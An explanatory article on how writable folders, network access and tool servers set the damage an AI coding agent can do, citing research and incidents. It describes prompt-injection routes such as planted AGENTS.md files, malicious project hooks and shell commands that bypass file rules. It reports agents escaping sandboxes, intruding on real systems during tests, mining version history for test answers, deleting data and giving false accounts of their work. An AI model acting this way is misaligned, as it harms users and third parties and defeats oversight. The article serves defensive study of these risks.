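# How writable folders, network access and third-party tool servers enlarge an AI agent's blast radius

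## What a deployed agent acts through and what sets its blast radius

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a project's files, edit them, run commands and fetch web pages, often without anyone watching each step. An agent's blast radius is everything that a single mistake, planted instruction or stolen credential can damage through it. Software engineers already used the term for the part of a system that a single fault takes down. Most of an agent's blast radius depends on choices that a user or administrator makes beforehand: which folders the agent may write to, which machines it may contact, which actions need approval, which outside tools it may call and which logins it holds.

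### How a tool call becomes an action

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the values to run it with. For example, a request might name the shell tool and supply the command that starts a project's tests. The request itself changes nothing on the computer. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the request and checks it against the user's settings. It may refuse the request, ask the user to decide, or pass it to an executor, the component that carries out the action. The executor can be a function inside the harness, a shell, a separate tool server or a cloud service. It acts on a resource, such as a file, a database or a machine across the network. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model writes another request.

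Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this same path in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on agent security. They point out that the path fixes only part of the agent's behaviour in advance, because each result feeds into the next plan, while the actions at the end have real effects under the user's authority. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) represents an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), for the model, its tools, the environment they run in and the authority available there. In Goel's account, risk arises when P exceeds what the task needs and tool calls run with the excess authority.

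Limits on an agent can apply at several points between the model and the action. A prompt instruction to leave the production folder alone acts on the model, while a permission rule acts on the request after the model has written it. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation, as of November 2026, that the harness enforces permission rules, whereas instructions shape only what the model tries to do.

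### The executors and the limit on each

Every process runs under an account, which the operating system uses to decide which files the process may open. Remote services use a login or token in much the same way. Whoever configures the agent therefore needs to know whose authority each executor uses and what limits its access to the resource, since both can vary even within one product.

The table, drawn from Anthropic's documentation of October and November 2026, gives them for Claude Code. Some of its terms need defining. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a process can read, write or contact. A hook is a command that the user registers for the harness to run at set moments, such as before each tool call. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a common protocol. It can run on the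 user's machine (local) or on someone else's (remote). A sub-agent is another model session that the agent starts for part of the task.

| Executor | Whose authority it uses | Limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | The user's account, inside the Claude Code process | Permission rules on file paths |
| Shell commands and the processes they start | The user's account | Permission rules on the command text, and the shell sandbox once the user turns it on |
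| Web fetch and web search | The user's Claude Code session | Permission rules, by domain for fetches |
| Command hooks | The user's account, with full access | Only isolation around the whole Claude Code process |
| Local MCP servers | The user's account, with full access | Permission rules on which tools the model may call; for what the server then does, only isolation around the whole process |
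| Remote MCP servers | Whatever login or token the user has given the server | Permission rules on which tools the model may call, and the scope of that login or token |
| Sub-agents | The user's account, through the executors above | Rules on which sub-agents may start, then the limit on each executor they call |

Four of the seven rows (shell commands, hooks and both kinds of MCP server) involve code that someone other than the model's developer may have written. Only the shell row has its own operating-system boundary, which is off by default. Anthropic notes that Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and that on other systems it does the same by default if the sandbox cannot start. Administrators can make the program exit instead.

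### Gaps between the limits

The shell sandbox does not cover local MCP servers because the harness starts them separately, outside it. Claude Code uses facilities of macOS or Linux to launch each shell command inside the sandbox, and every process that the command starts inherits the same limits. When the model calls a local MCP server's tool, the harness sends the server a message, and the server opens the file or connection itself. Confining shell commands to one project folder therefore does not put the same limit on a local server that copies files.

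The built-in Read tool and the web-fetch tool run inside the harness and follow its permission rules. Blocking a path for reading in the sandbox settings therefore does not stop the Read tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not restrict the web-fetch tool.

A wider boundary closes much of this gap. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options, from the shell sandbox up to a virtual machine with its own operating system. Only the shell sandbox leaves file tools, hooks and local MCP servers on the host. Containers, virtual machines and a beta tool called the sandbox runtime enclose the whole Claude Code process, so these all run inside the boundary too. A remote MCP server runs on its owner's machine, so none of these options contains it.

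Even a virtual machine contains only what the vendor runs in it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, executes its code in a virtual machine, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a decision to move local MCP servers out to the host. Inside the virtual machine, the servers were harder to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed local processes, such as databases, that had to run on the host. These are reasonable grounds for the move, but users can't assume that the tool servers run in the virtual machine just because Cowork does.

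Codex works differently. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of June 2026 its sandbox applied in the default permissions mode and covered built-in file operations as well as commands such as git and package managers. OpenAI treats the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox limits what Codex can technically do, while the approval policy determines which actions run at once, wait for a decision or fail. At least the first row of the table above would be wrong for Codex, so readers can't assume that a table made for one product applies to another.

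A limit on an agent's file tool can also fail to cover its shell. If a user forbids Claude Code to read a file of passwords, the harness applies that rule to tool calls before they run. Anthropic extends the rule to shell commands that the harness recognises as file commands, such as `cat` and `sed`, and to files named in a redirection. It does not block a Python script that opens the file itself, or a recursive search that never names the file, because the harness checks the text of the command, not what the process does once it runs. The University of Vermont's guide to these settings describes the file tools and the shell as two paths to the same files, each with its own layer of control.

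According to a UT Austin lecture slide, "Tool-layer rules govern tool calls, not the processes they start." Claude Code now applies a rule on the Read tool to `cat` on a private key, which the slide lists as something such a rule cannot stop. A script can still open the file. If no process should open a file, the user needs both a permission rule for the file tools and an operating-system limit for the shell.

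Both gaps stem from what Goel calls ambient authority, meaning credentials, network access and account privileges that a tool inherits from its surroundings without anyone granting them for the task. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios. The agent went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of the runs, depending on the scenario. Both scenarios at 100% involved secrets. In one, the secrets were stored in environment variables, and in the other, a pipeline script could send them out. In the scenario at 40%, the task needed only file tools, but the agent used the more powerful shell in four of the ten runs without any attacker involved. Ten runs of scenarios designed to expose a problem cannot show how common it is in practice, and lightweight defences substantially reduced the number of unsafe runs.

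### What blast radius measures

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the software engineer Jarmak (2026) defines blast radius as "the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach" before going further requires a new authorization decision. Jarmak derives it from the agent's effective capabilities: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's behalf.

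The blast radius includes everything the agent can reach, so an agent whose login can edit every repository in a company has all of them in its radius, even while it fixes a typo in one. The radius ends at the next authorization decision. If deleting a database requires a separate credential that the agent does not hold and a person must issue, the deletion is outside the radius. A warning in the prompt does not change the radius, because, as Jarmak argues, it is defined by the agent's authority and not by its instructions.

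Jarmak illustrates the definition with an incident from spring 2026, when a practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups could not be used for recovery because the same credentials gave access to both the live database and the backup store. Although the two were separate systems on an architecture diagram, the agent needed no further permission to destroy the second copy. The account is one person's report on an online forum, and Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence on containment consists of such reports, with no controlled comparison. How often this happens is unknown, but any operator can check in an afternoon whether one credential opens both stores.

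The radius is a separate quantity from the chance that anything goes wrong. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. As rough arithmetic:

expected damage = number of runs × chance of failure per run × average damage per failure

Better training and safeguards make an agent less likely to fail, but more access increases the damage a failure can do. Anthropic now treats it as routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

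The blast radius is an upper limit on the damage term, and most failures stay well below it. Jarmak cites Tang and colleagues, who analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that 90.5% of the episodes where an agent departed from its user's wishes took extra effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible harm. Their data cover only visible failures. The average is somewhat reassuring to a company running thousands of small tasks, but less useful to the owner of a database that an agent could irreversibly damage.

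### Where failures come from

Anthropic sorts the failures into three sources. The user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or, probably more often, carelessness. A careless user might run a destructive command they do not understand, or ask the agent to bypass a check they find annoying. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. An outside attacker may also work through the files, tools and network connections that the agent uses. Chen and colleagues use nine narrower classes of failure, including corrupted long-term memory, compromised plugins and one agent manipulating another.

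Anthropic observes that stronger models make fewer obvious errors than weaker ones but are better at finding routes to a goal that no one thought to block. It has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

Attackers typically use prompt injection. They plant instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, and the model follows them. This works because the user's request and the retrieved material reach the model in one stream of text. Jarmak points out that the model cannot detect hostile text by checking whether the text influenced its behaviour, since useful material influences it too. Chen and colleagues outline a typical scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports, one of which carries hidden instructions. The agent discloses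 cloud credentials and destroys the project's history, and the logs show only ordinary tool calls made with the developer's own privileges.

Unlike attempts to improve an agent's behaviour, a limit on its environment works the same way for every source of failure. If a credential never enters the sandbox, a process inside cannot send it out, whether the attempt results from a user's carelessness, a model's unexpected workaround or an attack.

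### Why a low failure rate is not enough

Defences against injection have become good. On Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures. Later models have improved on this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

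Repeated attempts mostly explain the gap between 0.1% and 5–6%. A hundred independent tries at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), which is higher than the measured figure. An attacker who can post to a public bug tracker can make the hundredth try with almost no extra effort. The benchmark contains only the attacks its makers thought of.

Some attacks leave the model almost nothing to detect. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside machine. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repeats. Defences in the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only environmental limits on outgoing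 traffic and on which files the agent could read could have stopped the attack.

The best figures on misbehaviour that starts with the model come from sandboxes that Anthropic deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) of Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting...* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside such a sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

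Two weeks later, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) reported fuller results in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave Claude models routine tasks in flawed sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the job. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, describes 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a hardened outer sandbox, with the released products' safeguards switched off. The tasks could stress urgency but never told or authorised the model to leave its sandbox. The researchers counted separately whether a model reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so without reasonable authorisation.

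The newest models did far better than their predecessors on the most serious of those counts. The rate was 0.6–1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) also reports these figures. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 12.7%. The newest models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios, so their behavior outside it had improved much more than their tendency to cross it.

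Clear instructions describing the sandbox and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked access cut attempts to reach outside by 68–96%. Adding a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action reduced unauthorised use to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. These are large effects for measures that take little effort. But the scenarios were designed to elicit such attempts, and Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as real-world rates or treating the measures as a substitute for repairing the sandbox. The figures of 3.1% and 0.6–1.6% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a further improvement within a fortnight.

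Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

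Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious. Four in 481 million is not the rate for agents with internet access, because the search was deliberately broad and its total was not limited to runs with an open connection. The nine in 43 comes from a setting where the connection was open throughout, though the task invited intrusion. Neither figure can be used to predict what an office agent will do. In both investigations, an open internet connection allowed a model's error to affect third parties.

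Even rare misbehaviour can add up over many runs in ordinary use. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one kind of misbehaviour, aimed at finishing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still mean up to a hundred cases in a million completions. The harm from each case depends on what the agent could reach at the time.

Boundaries can also fail, so an agent's actual blast radius may be larger than the one worked out from its settings. The same report mentions an outside tester who saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

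### The cost of not deploying

Tight limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a whole team, people lose more by not using them, until the benefits of adoption heavily outweigh the risks, provided that developers can make the products safe. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It has also applied the same reasoning against that interest, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from release in April 2026 because it judged the model's blast radius too high.

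Restricting an agent's permissions can also cause failures. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year of internal deployments, in which agents with very narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information and made poor decisions, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. Jarmak proposes setting read and write permissions separately. An agent diagnosing a failed software release can then read the logs, the configuration and the running version without being able to change them, and an identity with narrower permissions can make the one repair that somebody approves. Access to sensitive material still needs a limit, because the agent may disclose anything it can read.

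Containment can offset some of the work it requires by reducing the need for supervision. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that they gave many of them little scrutiny. An agent can run without asking at each step if it is inside a boundary that holds. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code for this purpose.

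## Choosing the folders an agent may write to

A writable root is a folder where an agent may create, change or delete files, including files in its subfolders. Users often choose one without noticing, because a coding agent treats the folder they start it in as its workspace. If they start it one level too high, in the folder that holds all their projects, every project is inside the blast radius.

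### From read-only to the whole disk

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex had three sandbox modes as of June 2026. In read-only mode, Codex reads files and answers questions but needs approval to edit anything, run commands or use the network. In workspace-write mode, it edits files and runs commands inside the workspace without approval but asks before editing files elsewhere. Full access removes the sandbox. On launch, Codex recommends workspace-write if the folder is under version control, such as Git, and read-only if it isn't, presumably because version control lets the user undo a bad edit.

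Codex's workspace includes the project and temporary folders such as `/tmp`, where other programs keep working files. The `/status` command lists the folders in the workspace. Within each writable root, however, Codex keeps some subfolders and everything in them read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git's settings, and `.agents` and `.codex` where they exist. If a project has a pointer file in place of the `.git` folder, Codex protects the folder it points to.

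Work that spans an application and a shared library needs several writable folders, or roots. In May 2026, OpenAI was testing permission profiles for this in Codex. A profile assigns read, write or deny to individual paths and can add folders to the workspace. Profiles build up in layers, so if a company's file lists one root and the user's own file lists another under the same profile name, both roots apply. Anyone who reads only one of the files will underestimate the agent's reach. Profiles also don't combine with the older sandbox modes. If an older sandbox setting appears in any active layer, Codex uses that setting and ignores the profile, including any rule that denied access to password files.

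A home directory holds personal documents, login keys and the settings of nearly every program its owner uses. If an agent can write to all of it, one mistaken command can erase it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of such accidents, cites an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory instead, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory. The command would have failed if the operating system had limited the agent's writes to the project folder. Codex lets a narrow rule override a broad one, so a user can deny access to the whole Documents folder and open a single subfolder for writing.

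Write access to the whole disk is hard to justify on a machine that anyone uses for other work. It can be reasonable inside a container, where the agent can reach only what somebody put there. OpenAI suggests running Codex with full access inside a container if the container is the intended boundary, but only on trusted projects, since a malicious project could still take anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

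Defaults differ between products. Zhong and colleagues compared the built-in file tools of six agents in spring 2026:

| Agent | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows, apart from a best-effort blocklist | Allows, apart from a best-effort blocklist |
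| Copilot in VS Code | Asks before writing | Refuses |

Cursor's file tools could therefore write outside the project without an approval prompt. For Codex, the table and OpenAI's page differ on whether an edit outside the workspace fails or triggers a request for approval. This may be because the file tool and the shell behave differently. A user can check by asking the agent to edit a harmless file one folder above the workspace.

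### Mount modes and links

Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine and mounts the workspace folder the user selects, which makes that folder visible inside the machine. It also mounts the `.claude` folder, and code in the machine can see nothing else on the host. Anthropic offers three mount modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Someone who wants a summary of a year's invoices can mount them read-only and give the agent a separate writable folder for the result. Administrators can also restrict which paths employees may mount.

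Any such limit depends on comparing paths correctly. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that stands for a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose the permitted folder is `reports` and it contains a link named `old` that leads to the user's private documents. The path `reports/old/tax.pdf` begins with the permitted folder, so a program that checks only the text of the path will approve it. The operating system then follows the link and opens a file outside `reports`. The program therefore has to find the file's real location first, then check that against the limit. Anthropic warns other developers to follow this order. Two dots in a path stand for the parent folder, and Codex rejects profile entries that use them to leave a workspace root.

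### Reading is a separate permission

A user can restore an overwritten file from a copy, but once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, the owner can only replace the password. Zhong and colleagues base their whole approach on this difference. Software can let changes happen and undo them later, but it has to stop a sensitive read before it occurs.

Many products restrict writing more tightly than reading. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code's shell lets the agent read files outside the workspace but write only inside it. That protects the user's other files from damage but leaves their contents open to the agent. Agents sometimes search more widely than the task requires. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory.

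In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests such systems by attacking them, recommends that a company block all reads from the most sensitive paths. The sandbox should be allowed to read other files outside the workspace only if the task strictly needs them, and if possible only while it starts up. Any other read outside the workspace should need the user's approval. NVIDIA classes these limits on reading as recommended and its limits on writing as mandatory. It is more lenient about reading because a sandbox often has to read files such as the shell's startup file to reproduce the developer's usual environment.

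Projects also contain secrets, typically in files ending in `.env` that hold passwords for databases and online services. A Codex profile can make all of these files unreadable while leaving the workspace writable. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for the matching files before the sandbox starts. If the pattern covers all subfolders, the user has to set a maximum search depth that reaches the deepest secret.

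### Writes that outlast the session

Most changed files do nothing until someone opens them, but some run or take effect automatically. A shell runs its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal, with the user's full privileges and outside any sandbox. Claude Code and similar harnesses run the hooks in their settings files, also outside the shell sandbox. At the start of each session, they load instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the model treats as directions. OpenAI also considers build steps, package managers' hooks and shared folders sensitive, because another tool or person may later run what the agent left there.

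A write to such a file can have effects outside the sandbox without further authorization, so the blast radius includes the write and everything it sets off. The write may also change the agent's limits, since many agents keep their lists of permitted commands in the project folder. Registering a new tool server in those settings has the same lasting effect.

Anthropic points out that a growing share of what an agent reads at startup survives from earlier sessions: product memory, instruction files, mounted workspaces and the saved state of long-running agents. If an injected instruction gets into any of these, the agent reads it again every time it starts. Anthropic expects that startup checks of this material will have to become more common.

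NVIDIA recommends that operating-system limits block writes outside the workspace, with occasional exceptions for ordinary files if the user approves. It says user approval should not be enough to let the agent write to its own configuration files, wherever they are, or to known sensitive paths such as shell startup files. Users should edit agent configuration by hand. One reason is approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes without reading. Another is that wrongly approving a change to a hook does more harm than damaging a single document, because it gives the attacker a command that runs repeatedly.

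Products follow this advice only in part. Codex's read-only subfolders cover its project settings, but `AGENTS.md` is not on the protected list, so in the default mode Codex can rewrite the instructions its next session will follow. One argument for leaving the file writable is that users might want Codex to update those instructions. A team that takes NVIDIA's view can make the file read-only in a permission profile.

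Claude Code also has protected paths, including `.git` and `.claude`. It never approves writes to them automatically, except in the mode that bypasses permissions and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. Anthropic tells users to use the bypass mode only in containers and virtual machines. Users can still approve a write to a protected path themselves, which NVIDIA would not allow. Deny rules apply in every mode, so a user who wants NVIDIA's stricter policy can deny edits to these paths. Like any rule on file tools, a deny rule needs a matching sandbox limit for the shell.

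The `.git` folder deserves protection because an agent that can write there can destroy the history the user would need for recovery, and because Git's settings can name programs for Git to run. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack your machine* quotes the security company Manifold Security, which advises people to inspect Git's settings before they start an agent in a project that arrived by zip archive, USB stick or shared drive with a `.git` folder already inside. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) of Google conclude more generally in *Beyond source code* that defenders must widen their definition of a malicious file to include the files that coding agents trust.

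### Project settings that acted before consent

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in Claude Code, all now fixed, that show how much a settings file can affect. Claude Code reads some settings from a file inside the project so that a whole team shares the same configuration. Anyone who can contribute to the project can change that file, and reviewers rarely examine it as closely as code.

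A flaw in the handling of hooks let a project run any command on the computer of a developer who opened it. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that the commands ran once the user agreed to trust the folder. The trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", and Donenfeld and Vanunu had expected a second question before anything ran. A flaw in the handling of MCP servers let commands run before the user could read the trust prompt.

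The last flaw let a project change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. The program then sent the user's API key, the credential for Anthropic's paid service, to the new address before the user had answered. The damage extended beyond the developer's computer, because whoever received the key could read, alter and delete files that the whole team had stored in its shared workspace on that service.

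Anthropic's own account of reports from this period differs on one point: it describes a hook that ran before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic's fix was to delay reading and running a project's settings until the user has accepted the prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the fix for the hook flaw as a clearer warning. The fixes took 19 to 61 days from the report, and Anthropic had completed them all by the end of December 2025.

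Even when a trust prompt works, the user still has to decide whether to trust files they may never have opened. The prompt also covers only the moment they answer. If an agent with write access to a shared project changes the project's hooks, the change can reach every colleague who later downloads the project and trusts it. NVIDIA cites this risk as a reason to forbid agents from editing hooks inside the workspace as well as outside it.

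### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that began in a customer's Downloads folder, which few people think of as a project. A coding agent working there tried to install a known malicious software package. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, blocked the installation before any code ran and traced the instruction to an `AGENTS.md` file in the folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knows how it got there.

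A web page can choose a file's name and contents and save it to the Downloads folder without a click from the user. Operating systems stop downloaded programs from running until the user approves them, but a text file triggers no such check. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved Forever's demonstration file without asking, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Forever showed that this route works, but not that anyone had used it against the customer.

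Forever then ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine. According to David, the attack on Codex succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the researchers ran the real package once. The attack executed code and changed Codex's machine-wide settings, so the change would load in later sessions in any folder. With a different file, which the researchers wrote, Claude Code leaked a login token in about half of the tests.

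Codex's documented defaults should hinder this attack. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which normally include Downloads, and its machine-wide settings lie outside the workspace. Readers would need to know which permissions the tests used before applying the 90% figure to their own computers.

Forever also reports that at about half of its customers, at least one person runs an agent in a Downloads folder. The share of all users or sessions is much lower. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the numbers come from a company advertising its own product and that nobody has checked them independently. It adds that since September 2026 Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` in folders that have no `CLAUDE.md`, so a single planted file can now reach both products.

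Forever is partly right to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. Codex can start in read-only mode until the user trusts a folder, but trust in a Downloads folder soon goes out of date because websites keep adding files to it. Choosing a workspace also means choosing whose instructions the agent will follow. David advises against ever starting an agent in Downloads or any folder the user does not control. Moving the files for a task to a new folder takes a few seconds and avoids the problem if the user checks them first.

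### What 290 public reports show

Attacks account for only a small part of the reported damage. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software flaws. The reports covered 13 agents, led by Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61.

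The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled the causes and consequences of 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work against their own labels and reviewed the rest.

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Overwriting included replacing working code with stubs and emptying files. If the agent can still change existing files in Cowork's mount mode without deletion, as the name suggests, that mode would not prevent overwriting, the most common harm.

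In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project, affecting system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. An enforced limit on writing outside the project folder would have prevented most of the damage to system and user files, and a read limit could have protected the secrets. In the remaining 58%, the harm occurred inside the project, where the agent was supposed to work. Choosing a narrow writable folder does not prevent this harm, so the user needs a way to undo the agent's changes.

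Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

The researchers found prompt injection in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model had taken a wrong action, such as deleting every file in a project when the user had asked it to delete the files the model had created. In 77 reports (27%), shell commands bypassed the rules on file tools, the gap that Claude Code's documentation warns about.

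Tighter settings also caused problems. In 41 reports, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or failed to protect files inside its boundary. Users who were repeatedly blocked sometimes turned the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These percentages are not rates for agents in general, because nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. People post about a lost drive far more readily than about a file they quickly restored, so the share of unrecoverable cases is probably too high. Leaks may be underrepresented because victims can fail to notice them. The counts for each product partly reflect how many people use it and whether it has a public issue tracker, so they cannot rank products by safety. The reports end in March 2026, and newer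 models may make fewer of these mistakes. The study is most useful as evidence of which kinds of harm happen and which limits fail to prevent them.

### Writes that the user can undo

Many developers can already undo an agent's changes with version control, and OpenAI recommends committing work often so that they can do this in small steps. But Git tracks only the files that the user has added to it, which excludes anything outside the project and usually secrets and large data files too. Backups that the agent cannot reach cover more files, but they may be hours old.

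Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, to fill these gaps. It is a layer of the Linux operating system between the agent and the real disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version in a holding area and leaves the original alone. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. Later commands see the changed version, so the agent can work normally. At the end, the user sees a list of what the agent added, changed, deleted and renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes to the disk, a decision the agent cannot make itself.

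YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Going back cannot undo the exposure of a secret, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files with rules that the user assigns to paths: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. When opening a file requires the user's approval, YoloFS holds the request until the user answers and refuses it if no answer comes. The rule applies whichever command opens the file, so the agent cannot get around it through the shell.

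The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal; when a deployment script deleted the source folder, for example, it assumed the deletion was part of the deployment. YoloFS kept the original files intact on disk in all 11 tasks, so a user who spotted the changes in the list could have rejected them.

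On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 and succeeded every time, so YoloFS improved on Claude Code's ordinary prompts but not on Codex. YoloFS was only slightly slower than the ordinary filesystem. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it took 3.5 seconds longer, all of it spent applying more than 100,000 changed files at the end.

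The projects in the 11 tasks had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. In a large build that changes thousands of files, the agent and the user could more easily miss one. The researchers also designed the tasks themselves and tried YoloFS with only one agent and model. Its integration with Claude Code passes the agent's commands through YoloFS, but a local MCP server would presumably still write straight to the disk. YoloFS also can't unsend a message or restore a row in a remote database. However, YoloFS, whose code is public, does protect the original files on a Linux machine even when the agent misjudges what a command has done.

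## Choosing what an agent may reach over the network

Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment for another machine. A layer such as YoloFS can restore a file that an agent deleted, but nobody can recall a file that has left the machine. An open connection lets an agent send its user's data to strangers and act on strangers' systems.

NVIDIA's red team includes control of outbound network connections among its mandatory limits. Without it, an attacker who gets a planted instruction to the agent doesn't need to exploit any other software flaw. An ordinary command can send the keys and source code on a developer's computer to the attacker, or open a connection that lets the attacker control the computer directly.

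### No network, an allowlist or open access

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else refused. It sits between having no network and having all of it:

| Access | What a shell command and its child processes can contact | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside the sandbox | Harm to local files, and code left behind that someone later runs with a connection |
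| Allowlist | The listed destinations | Anything that a listed destination lets a visitor do |
| Open | Any machine that the user's own programs could contact | Sending any readable file anywhere, fetching any program, acting on any site |

The harness checks the command an agent runs but not the child processes that command starts. For example, a command that runs a project's tests may start a script, which starts a download program. NVIDIA points out that attackers often use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. OpenAI applies Codex's destination rules to the scripts, programs and subprocesses that a command starts.

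A "no network" setting restricts only the shell commands an agent runs. The harness still sends whatever the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on its vendor's servers. The setting also doesn't cover tools that run outside the shell, such as Claude Code's web-fetch tool or a local tool server.

### Codex's network settings

As of June 2026, Codex's default mode for local work gave commands no network and asked the user for approval when a command needed it. One setting turns on network access for commands. Another turns on a filtering proxy, a program that relays connections and refuses those that break the user's rules. Together they produce these results:

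| Network access | Filtering proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | No connections, and nothing for the proxy to filter |
| On | Off | Unrestricted direct connections |
| On | On | Only the connections that the rules allow |

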